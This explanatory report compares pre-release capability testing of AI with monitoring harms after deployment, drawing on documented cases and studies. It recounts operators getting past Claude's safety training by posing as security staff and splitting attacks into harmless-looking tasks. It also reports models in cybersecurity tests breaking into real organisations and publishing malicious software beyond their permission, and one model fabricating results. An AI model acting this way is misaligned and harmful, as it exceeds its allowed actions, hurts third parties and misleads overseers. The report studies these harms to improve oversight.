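# Monitoring Real-World Harms from Deployed AI Systems Compared with Research-Focused Evaluation

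## What capability testing and harm monitoring each measure

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models usually test them before release. In a capability evaluation, a tester gives a model a set of tasks under controlled conditions and scores its performance. Someone then deploys a system built on the model, putting it to use for the public, for customers or inside the organisation that built it. Post-deployment monitoring is any repeated measurement of the system, its use or its effects after that point. Harm monitoring is the part that measures damage to people, property and institutions.

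Medicine has long combined testing with monitoring. A drug company runs trials before approval, and the US Food and Drug Administration monitors the drug's effects across the population afterwards. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) used this example to argue for something similar in AI. Testing before release is now common for AI too, but monitoring afterwards is much less settled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary but little agreement on how to do it.

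### One product from training to use

A homework chatbot for secondary schools, for example, runs on a model built by an organisation called the developer. During training, the developer can record how much computing power it uses, which texts it trains the model on and how well the model predicts text it has not yet seen. Outsiders learn little of this beyond what they can estimate from published papers. Nobody can measure use at this stage because no pupil has used the chatbot yet.

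Next, in the capability evaluation, the developer gives the model several thousand school mathematics problems and counts the right answers. It also tries to get the model to explain things it should refuse to, such as how to build a bomb. An outside evaluator can repeat both tests if the developer grants access.

Some researchers go further and test the learner. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and compared how much each group improved on material from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, with "equivalent" defined as within a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the students' gains varied). This is about as close as a test of this kind gets to measuring effects on people, but it still covers only students in sessions arranged for them.

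At release, a second organisation, the deployer, often puts a system built on the model to use. For example, a small education company might rent access to the model, instruct it to behave like a patient tutor, and sell the result to schools. Information about the system's use is then spread across several parties. Stein and Dunlop traced it through four: the host that makes the model available, the application provider, the users, and the people affected by the use. In the tutor example, the host can count requests and see which applications send them. The education company keeps the conversations as usage data. Only the pupil knows whether she worked through the explanation or copied out the last line. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its files and run them, the developer may see none of this information.

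If several million pupils use the chatbot every week, the education company can count sessions, complaints and the share of conversations that end with a finished answer. It cannot tell from its logs whether pupils can still do the mathematics on their own. Schools have that evidence in their examination marks, which can fall even when homework improves.

*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) reports a study in which some students of mathematical proof got access to an AI tutor earlier than others. The early group scored 2.71 points higher on homework assigned before the others had access (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 5.09), and the gap closed once everyone had the tutor. The early group had no such advantage in the exams. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports the same pattern in homework and exams, and adds that students who used the chatbot more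 later scored lower. This last finding is weaker evidence, because students chose how much to use the chatbot and the less confident ones used it most.

A deployer's choices may change how an AI system affects its users. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports on AI tools that teaching staff set up themselves. In 19 of the classes, the tools included coaches that guide a student's reasoning and withhold the answer. The model's mathematics score alone would have given a school little idea whether to expect this improvement.

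### The vocabulary of harm

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system, or somebody's use of it, contributed to actual harm. For example, a pupil might burn her hand while following a chatbot's mistaken instructions for a chemistry experiment. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, gives a fuller definition that covers injury to health (including psychological harm), disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The link to the AI system may be indirect, and the harm can occur before release, for instance if a developer infringes copyright by training on proprietary material.

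A hazard is an event or condition in which an AI system could plausibly have led to harm. The chemistry instructions are a hazard while the chatbot gives them out and nobody acts on them. A near miss is an event that came close to causing harm but did not, such as when a teacher stops a pupil who has already begun to pour.

Cataloguers classify near misses differently, so their counts of "AI incidents" may differ even when they agree on the facts. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, counts them as incidents only if something outside the system prevented the harm, according to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). A worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot would qualify, but a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually would not. By that rule, the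 archive would include the teacher's intervention but not a case in which a filter in the chatbot blocked the same instructions.

Misuse is harm caused by a person who deliberately uses an AI system for a harmful purpose. For example, a fraudster might have the homework chatbot write letters that pose as a school's finance office and ask parents for fees. The chatbot may be working as designed when it writes them. Malfunction is harm caused by a system behaving in a way that neither its developer nor its user intended, as with the chemistry instructions.

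Lost learning involves neither misuse nor malfunction of the chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, has a third category for such cases, systemic risks, which includes effects on employment and human autonomy. An archive of events can't easily capture these risks. Atherton and McGregor's editors normally leave out aggregate findings that nobody can trace to an identifiable episode, so a million pupils could each learn slightly less without adding one incident to the archive. The editors also leave out errors that occur only in testing, since even an alarming benchmark failure has not yet affected anyone.

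Incident counts mean little without a measure of exposure, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines as "the opportunity for harm to occur". For the chatbot, exposure might be the number of pupils who use it. Suppose 20 pupils burn themselves in a year when two million use it, and 30 do the next year, when six million use it. Incidents have risen by half, but the harm rate, which is harm divided by exposure, has fallen from ten per million pupils to five. The count also depends on how readily people report incidents, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. For example, a newspaper story about one burned hand could prompt people to report a dozen older cases.

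### An early proposal for governments

In 2021 few public bodies were collecting any of this systematically. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone (then at the University of Cambridge) and Jack Clark (then at the AI company Anthropic) proposed that governments build the capacity to do so themselves. They pointed out that governments already used inflation figures and traffic data to guide policy, but had been unprepared for facial recognition and deepfakes (convincingly faked video), even though researchers had worked on both for years beforehand. They also distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something once, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect changes.

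Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor two broad categories. The first was the capabilities and impacts of systems already deployed, and their main example was facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. The following year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined more than a hundred such systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. Both were periodic audits, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of results.

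The second category was the development and deployment of new capabilities. Officials would track which research fields attract papers, how scores on standard tests change, and how much computing power and data go into new systems. They could also judge how mature the technology is in fields that matter to policy, such as medical diagnosis or software that attacks other software.

Whittlestone and Clark worried that a new measurement office might produce information no policymaker needed, so they suggested starting with pilot projects, each tied to a known policy problem:

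- surveying AI datasets to find out whom they leave out, and paying to fill the gaps
- using publication records to judge a country's strengths in research
- holding competitions to measure progress, for example in finding weaknesses in widely used vision systems
- funding better assessment methods in commercially important areas
- tracking the use of AI for economically important tasks, to prepare for changes in jobs
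- monitoring concrete cases of harm at national level
- monitoring adoption of AI sector by sector
- monitoring who controls the talent, computing power and data on which progress depends

Only the sixth of these counts harm directly. The facial recognition audits concern deployed products, but they test the software on prepared sets of images and do not identify people hurt by false matches. Whittlestone and Clark also ruled out access to company information beyond what an ordinary customer could expect to get, which makes the scheme easier to accept but limits what it can detect. An official who subscribed to the homework chatbot and questioned it all day would still not know how many pupils had received the chemistry instructions.

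They predicted three things if governments did nothing. First, private interests would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy technology that harms others, and governments would have no tools to respond. Second, the knowledge gap between governments and companies would widen, so deployments would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried, ill-informed laws. Third, others would fill that gap, most likely companies funding measurement schemes that suited their commercial interests.

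The predictions are too vague to score easily. On the second, Stein and Dunlop judged three years later that most governments still did not know whether their own courts or utility companies used AI. This shows a wide gap, but not necessarily a widening one. On the third, private schemes do exist. One is Clio, a tool from Clark's own company that finds patterns in how people use its chatbot, though its existence does not establish whose interests it serves.

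### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues started their survey from five papers, including Whittlestone and Clark's. They worked at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which published the survey in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They followed citations from the five papers to a first set of 23 papers and drafted a list of monitoring categories, with some help from three language models they had asked to classify the abstracts.

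Between April and May 2025 the centre held three online workshops. One had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest, for NIST's AI Consortium, had 157 attendees, who had to propose categories of their own before seeing the official draft. The reading list meanwhile grew to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme and revised the categories as they went. They ended with six, to which the homework chatbot supplies examples:

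- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended? The education company checks that the chatbot still solves quadratic equations after a model update.
- Operational: does it maintain consistent service? Engineers watch whether it slows down on Sunday evenings.
- Human factors: is it transparent to people, and of high quality? Researchers study whether pupils notice when it is wrong.
- Security: is it secure against attacks and misuse? Staff look for users who have talked it out of its restrictions.
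- Compliance: does it adhere to the relevant rules? A lawyer checks how it handles children's data.
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing? Someone has to decide what that would mean for a pupil.

This list shows what specialists discuss, but it does not rank harms by frequency or severity. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, while security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors.

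The paper's scope matters more for anyone interested in harm. To keep the task manageable, it covers only measurements of an AI system and the components that interact with it directly. It leaves out societal indicators, broad economic trends and the spread of AI models. Even the sixth category is limited to measurements of the system, because its definition covers "system properties that have wide downstream impacts".

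Monitoring a system and monitoring its effects on society are different tasks. The education company could find out within a day how often its chatbot gives complete answers. Finding out whether the chatbot is making a country's pupils worse at mathematics would require national examination results, a record of who used it, and data on a comparable group who did not. No single organisation is likely to hold all three.

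### The two activities compared

Capability testing and harm monitoring differ more clearly in the decisions they inform than in when they take place. An audit of a facial recognition product already on sale is post-deployment monitoring, yet it works much like a laboratory test, and *StudentBench* measures people without waiting for a product to spread. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies could make that decision without evidence that anyone had been harmed. Harm monitoring depends on someone having been harmed or nearly harmed, and it informs decisions about systems that people already use.

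| | Capability evaluation | Harm monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Usually before release | Repeatedly, from deployment onwards |
| Setting | Controlled; the tester chooses the tasks | Working use; users choose the tasks |
| What people count | Tasks completed, dangerous requests fulfilled | Incidents, near misses, harm rates, changes in outcomes such as exam marks |
| Who holds the data | The developer, and evaluators to whom it grants access | Hosts, deployers, users, affected people and public bodies, each with a part |
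| Decision it informs | Whether to release a model, and with what safeguards | Whether to correct, restrict or withdraw a system, and where regulators should look |

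## Documented abuses and failures of deployed AI

Real cases can be hard to classify. Often nobody knows how large the harm was, and sometimes people dispute whether AI contributed to it at all.

### Sexual images of real people

In September 2023, girls in Almendralejo, a town in south-west Spain, learned that boys they knew were sharing fake nude pictures of them. The boys had taken ordinary photographs from social media and put them through an app that generates a naked body to go with a real face. Mothers made the case public, and about twenty girls came forward, some as young as 11. In 2024 a youth court sentenced fifteen minors to a year's probation. Nobody would have learned anything new from a capability test of the app, because its makers sold it for creating nude images of people.

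By the end of 2025, anyone on the social network X could type a request for its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, and Grok would post the results publicly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes pictures in which Grok had undressed children, put them in sexual poses and sometimes shown them coming to physical harm. It puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

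Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at another group, AI Forensics, examined Grok's output using 50,000 posts that mentioned it between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those were of people who appeared to be women. Neither percentage measures the number of victims, since some users may have altered pictures of themselves.

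Grok's sexualized images were public, so people could find them without X's internal records. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, a week after first contacting X. A nationwide restriction on Grok was taking effect in Malaysia the same day, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). By 15 January, X had announced that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothing. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, noted reports that the change did not cover the separate Grok Assistant, and that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still make swimwear pictures of real people that morning.

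Official action after that was slow. In February Ofcom pointed out limits in how the UK's Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots, and in October it was still publishing updates on its investigation. The European Commission is also investigating. An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. Vergnolle argues that the EU's existing Digital Services Act should have helped prevent the scandal.

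A tester could have found the problem in an afternoon by uploading a photograph of a clothed adult and asking Grok to undress her. The test would have shown what the model could do and whether it refused, but the tester could not have used it to predict the 23,000 images, because that number depended on X making the function available to all its users.

### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

Voice cloning lets a caller speak in someone else's voice, copied from a recording. In a "distress scam," a grandmother hears what sounds like her grandson in an emergency and sends money. Criminals also use fake videos of public figures to sell investments that do not exist.

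The latest official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which reported AI-related losses separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) puts losses from all cyber-enabled crime at nearly $21 billion. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* breaks down the AI-linked losses, and an FBI brochure gives the totals for each type of crime.

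| Type of crime, 2025 | Losses linked to AI | All reported losses | AI-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $893 million | Nearly $21 billion | About 4% |
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | About 7% |
| Business email compromise (criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect payments) | Over $30 million | $3 billion | About 1% |

Investment fraud accounts for about 70% of AI-linked losses. Distress scams, probably the best-known use of voice cloning, account for less than 1%, or a little over $5 million, according to PPC Land. Older adults lost $352 million of the total, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Financial losses are also an incomplete measure of the problem. PPC Land notes that job applicants have used faked voices and video in online interviews, and that this fraud does not seem to aim at large sums.

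The FBI warns that these figures may be too low, because synthetic content is getting harder to detect. Much investment fraud may not have used AI, so the small AI share in that category does not show that most victims failed to recognise the technology, as iTnews infers it does. The count could also be too high, because it includes any complaint that refers to AI, and somebody who lost money to a bogus trading site that advertised an "AI-powered" strategy might well mention it.

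A laboratory can measure how closely a cloned voice matches the original and whether listeners can tell them apart, but how many people will pay a scammer depends on what the caller knows about the family and whether anyone calls back the relative being impersonated. AARP advises victims to report the crime to the police and the FBI, which helps investigators connect cases. Developers can also close scammers' accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

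### Cyberattacks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

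Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by Anthropic's estimate, at a speed no human team could match. The operators got around Claude's safety training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public, so the operators had to check its results.

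Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. Its report does not name the victims, and the 80 to 90% figure is based on the company's interpretation of its own records. Anthropic sells AI and uses the episode to argue that defenders should adopt it, though a company gains little by announcing that spies have used its product.

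Ten months later, Anthropic reported that the same approach had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One actor, whom the company links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. CyberScoop also highlights a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran an "exploit foundry", a workshop for turning software flaws into means of attack.

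Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, so nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from them. They do show that attackers can hack without the company's most capable models. All of the hacking used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found none on Fable or Mythos, which have extra safeguards against it.

Anthropic had predicted that such capabilities would develop, but was struck by how quickly they did so at scale. Tests of refusal are easier to fool than tests of skill. Asking a model outright for help in attacking a bank shows only how it treats a criminal who admits to being one. The espionage group said it was doing defensive work, and no single request gave it away. An attacker's technical skill used to suggest a well-funded state service, but Anthropic no longer treats it as a reliable sign of one. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber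 threats*, also question whether technical sophistication shows how much risk an attacker poses.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Several families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of relatives by suicide. Megan Garcia brought one of the earliest cases, against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, and Google, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers a chatbot's output. The ruling did not establish that the chatbot had caused the death. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that Character.AI and Google were settling with families, and a settlement ends a case without a verdict on that question.

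Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that the chatbot isolated him from the people close to him and became his "suicide coach". They also allege, according to Fortune (2025), that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, which would mean that the company's response failed even though its monitoring worked.

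OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company answered in court that Adam had told ChatGPT about risk factors that began several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Both descriptions of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still do harm in its other replies. A tester who sends one worrying message and checks that the reply offers help would pass such a chatbot. To find the failure that the Raines allege, the tester would have to imitate a vulnerable teenager over a long series of conversations and have a standard for judging the series as a whole.

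The suits against OpenAI were still pending in January 2026. One law firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed seven of them in California in November 2025, according to AEI, a US think tank. Other claims concern adults, including a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas. The law center and Character.AI issued a joint statement that credited Character.AI with "decisive steps" on the safety of teenagers.

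Lawsuits are a poor guide to the scale of harm because they cover only families who had the chat records, a lawyer and the will to go through the death again in public. Estimates of how many users talk to a chatbot about suicide don't show it either, since they measure conversations and not what happened afterwards.

### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition

Police use facial recognition software to compare a picture, such as a security camera still, with a collection of known faces and find the most similar ones. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Georgia counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States that followed from police reliance on such matches. *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026), from the legal information site Recording Law, gives the ACLU's count as at least 15.

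Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, was arrested after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. Police there had searched the software using grainy surveillance photographs of a man who had tried to lure a young girl at a McDonald's. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph out of a line-up, and the police got a warrant, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Dillon says he has never been to the town, and number-plate scans showed no trace of his car near the scene. He sued in June 2026. In *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), the ACLU accuses the police of concealing evidence that would have cleared him.

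The line-up in that case is weaker independent confirmation than it appears, because software that searches for lookalikes will supply the witness with a lookalike.

Police can also receive a facial recognition match second-hand. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over withdrawals that someone else had made from Maryland banks. According to the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*, a bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to a mailing list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition and replied with Williams as a purported match, which the bank shared with detectives. In another case, according to the ACLU of Florida, a man spent three months in jail in Florida and lost his job, his home and custody of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges.

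NIST's 2019 tests had clearly shown that facial recognition software makes mistakes. But an error rate measured on prepared images does not reliably predict how the software will perform on a grainy still, or whether an officer will check where the suspect was that day.

The people arrested and their lawyers brought these cases to light, and most of the response has come through lawsuits and complaints. When the ACLU sued the Detroit police in 2021 on behalf of Robert Williams, supporters of facial recognition called his arrest an isolated mistake, but a dozen more cases make that claim hard to defend. The known cases don't show how common such arrests are, because they leave out anyone who never learned that software had identified them, and a harm rate can't be calculated without the number of searches.

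### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab. The Decoder estimates that 120 children died, while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the death toll at more than 170 people, most of them students. Journalists reported within days that the United States had probably carried out the strike, and US officials later told them that a military investigation had reached the same conclusion.

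The campaign as a whole used AI. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting program, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Anthropic's Claude was used with Maven, but reports differ on how. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not create targets directly.

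AI's role in the choice of this building is much less clear. The school had once been part of the military base next door, but a fence was built between them some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data may have been responsible. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note because military systems did not share information.

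Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* concludes from its sources that people made the mistake. Reviewers who relied on old information had little reason to doubt that the building was military, although recent satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Defense One (2026) accepts the same facts but partly blames the technology, arguing that Maven moved targets along faster than people could validate them. A US commander had said that AI lets planners do hours or days of work in seconds.

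These two accounts are compatible. The wrong record was older than the AI system, so a slow, manual process might have used it too. Semafor's evidence shows that humans erred, but not that they would have made the same error at a slower pace. Whether speed mattered depends on facts that are not public: how this building got onto the list, how long anyone spent checking it, and how often reviewers caught such errors before Maven.

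A rehearsal of the whole targeting process, with some out-of-date records planted in it, might have exposed the weakness. A capability test of the language model would have been little use, because a model can summarise a false record accurately. According to Just Security, the United Nations condemned the strike, members of both parties in Congress expressed concern, and the Pentagon began an investigation.

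### Models that attacked real systems during tests

In 2026, some capability tests themselves caused damage. Anthropic began reviewing its old cybersecurity tests that July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found nothing else as severe.

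In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup of the tests, which an outside company had built, gave it access. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public site. The site removed it within the hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic initially got through to two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

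In July, Anthropic put most of the blame on the faulty setup, since the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It revised this explanation in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to the model's behavior, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company found no attempt to hide evidence and no sign of goals beyond the task.

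The tests had measured real hacking skill. Anthropic also checks how its models behave before release, but those checks did not reveal a risk of misconduct this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting evidence about whether it was real. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

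So a test could have revealed the problem once somebody knew what to look for. But the percentages don't measure the risk in ordinary use, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and some models concluded, correctly in this case, that the environment was a simulation.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspect transcripts. It later set requirements for outside companies that run such tests, and gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access for an investigation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that one partner had built all four tests, and treats the incidents as a problem with suppliers more than with models. The supplier's role explains how the models reached the internet but not what they did there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security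 efforts* (2026) also mentions a similar incident in which the supplier had no part. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

### Who noticed

Victims or their families exposed the Almendralejo images, the frauds, the deaths and the arrests, because they knew that something had happened to them. The companies that Claude broke into did not know about the intrusions, and only those who held the transcripts could tell them. Similarly, the developer discovered the espionage campaign because it was monitoring its own service. If the spies had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have had any records to search.

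Journalists and campaign groups did the most to establish the scale of the Grok images, and journalists reconstructed the Minab strike from official leaks. Courts have detected few harms on their own, but a lawsuit obliges a company to answer. For example, OpenAI's account of Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT is public because his parents sued.

Governments mostly learned of these harms from others. Ofcom acted on outside reports, and the FBI counts the complaints people choose to send it. None of the seven kinds of case came to light through continuous official measurement of the kind Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021. As a result, the delays varied. Regulators were asking about Grok within days, but Anthropic's January intrusion went undiscovered for about seven months, even though the company had records of it in its own files and the means to find it.

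### Whether AI caused the harm

The Grok images are easy to attribute because Grok both generated and posted them, and the images themselves are the harm. AI's role in fraud is harder to establish because victims often can't tell whether the voice on the phone was synthetic, and the FBI has little information beyond what victims write in their reports.

In other cases, AI was clearly involved, but people disagree about how much it contributed to the harm. Without the software's match, the Jacksonville Beach police would have had no reason to suspect a crabber 300 miles away. But the harm also depended on the police treating the match as good evidence and ignoring the signs against it. The case can fairly be called both bad policing and an AI incident, since the OECD's definition includes harms linked only indirectly to an AI system.

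The hardest part is usually determining what would have happened without AI. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case depends on this question, as does the disagreement over Minab. Anthropic faces the same problem when it tries to estimate "uplift", how much more harm an attacker did with AI than they would have done without it. It looks at the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but it never sees the same group attempt the same attack without AI.

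Incident databases have to describe events even when the cause is uncertain. The OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, states that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused the fatal error in Minab. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* calls the targeting system "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly" implicated. The public evidence supports only the more cautious wording. Anyone who uses the OECD's entry to count deaths caused by AI would add more than 160 to the total based on a claim that no investigation has confirmed.

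Anthropic was unusually well placed to investigate Mythos 5's actions because it had a complete record of them and could rerun the model from the middle of that record with one piece of evidence changed. Investigators of a suicide or an air strike cannot repeat the event without the AI to see whether it would have ended differently.

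## How well laboratory tests predict harm in use

Suppose a chatbot names the right illness in 95% of written medical cases, and its developer concludes that people who ask it about their symptoms will rarely come to harm. That conclusion depends on more than the score. It also requires that:

- the written cases measure what patients need from the chatbot
- patients describe their symptoms as fully as the written cases do, and understand the answers
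- the chatbot has the same tools and settings in use as it had in the test
- it behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test
- the test is large enough to reveal failures that are rare but serious

Bengio and colleagues call the difference between an AI system's test results before release and its performance in the real world an "evaluation gap". The evidence for this gap is stronger on some points than on others, and some of the best evidence comes from other tests that are closer to real use.

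### What a score measures

Many tests use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by a shortcut, so its score overstates its skill. Other tests measure something that is easy to count but only loosely related to harm. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), which looks at how researchers evaluate mental health chatbots, finds that the measures easiest to compute reveal least about clinical risk. It cites an analysis of 114 studies of systems that talk directly to clients. Most of those studies measured what users thought of the system, not whether they got better. The paper also warns against treating refusal as safety, because models trained to refuse often failed to spot factual errors in clinical documents.

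The choice of grader can also change the result. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether models hold back when a medical question lacks essential information. AI graders tended to give higher marks to models from their own company, and changing the grader changed which model appeared least likely to commit to an answer too soon.

Even an accurate score for a model may provide little information about the institution that uses it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that speech recognition software makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A laboratory can measure that error rate, but if a court uses the software for its transcripts, the harm depends on whether anyone corrects them before they enter the official record.

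### The same chatbots, with and without people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study at the University of Oxford, provides the clearest evidence that users differ from testers. Each of the 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, received up to two of ten medical scenarios. They had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best choice for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

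The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted. Each of the four groups completed 600 scenarios. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and had a language model play the patient in another 300 conversations.

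| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A simulated patient using the model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A human participant using the model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Information got lost at two stages. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of cases, compared with 91 to 99% when they were given the whole scenario. Participants often left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants also often failed to use the right answer when they got one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and the conditions participants chose were not much more likely to be right.

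Small differences in wording could also change the chatbot's advice. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients' success in choosing a course of action only weakly predicted real participants' success, and their success in naming conditions did not predict how well real participants named them. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose correctly or all ten chose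 wrongly.

The study has limits. It ran from August to October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. They may also be better at asking patients for missing details, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher test scores will help real users. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine their symptoms, and someone in pain might describe them more or less carefully.

The study also did not measure harm. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, but was no better at choosing what to do. Using a chatbot therefore did not measurably lead more people to the wrong choice than a web search did. The study was itself a controlled test that a developer could run before release, and it shows that testing without human participants is a poor substitute for testing with them.

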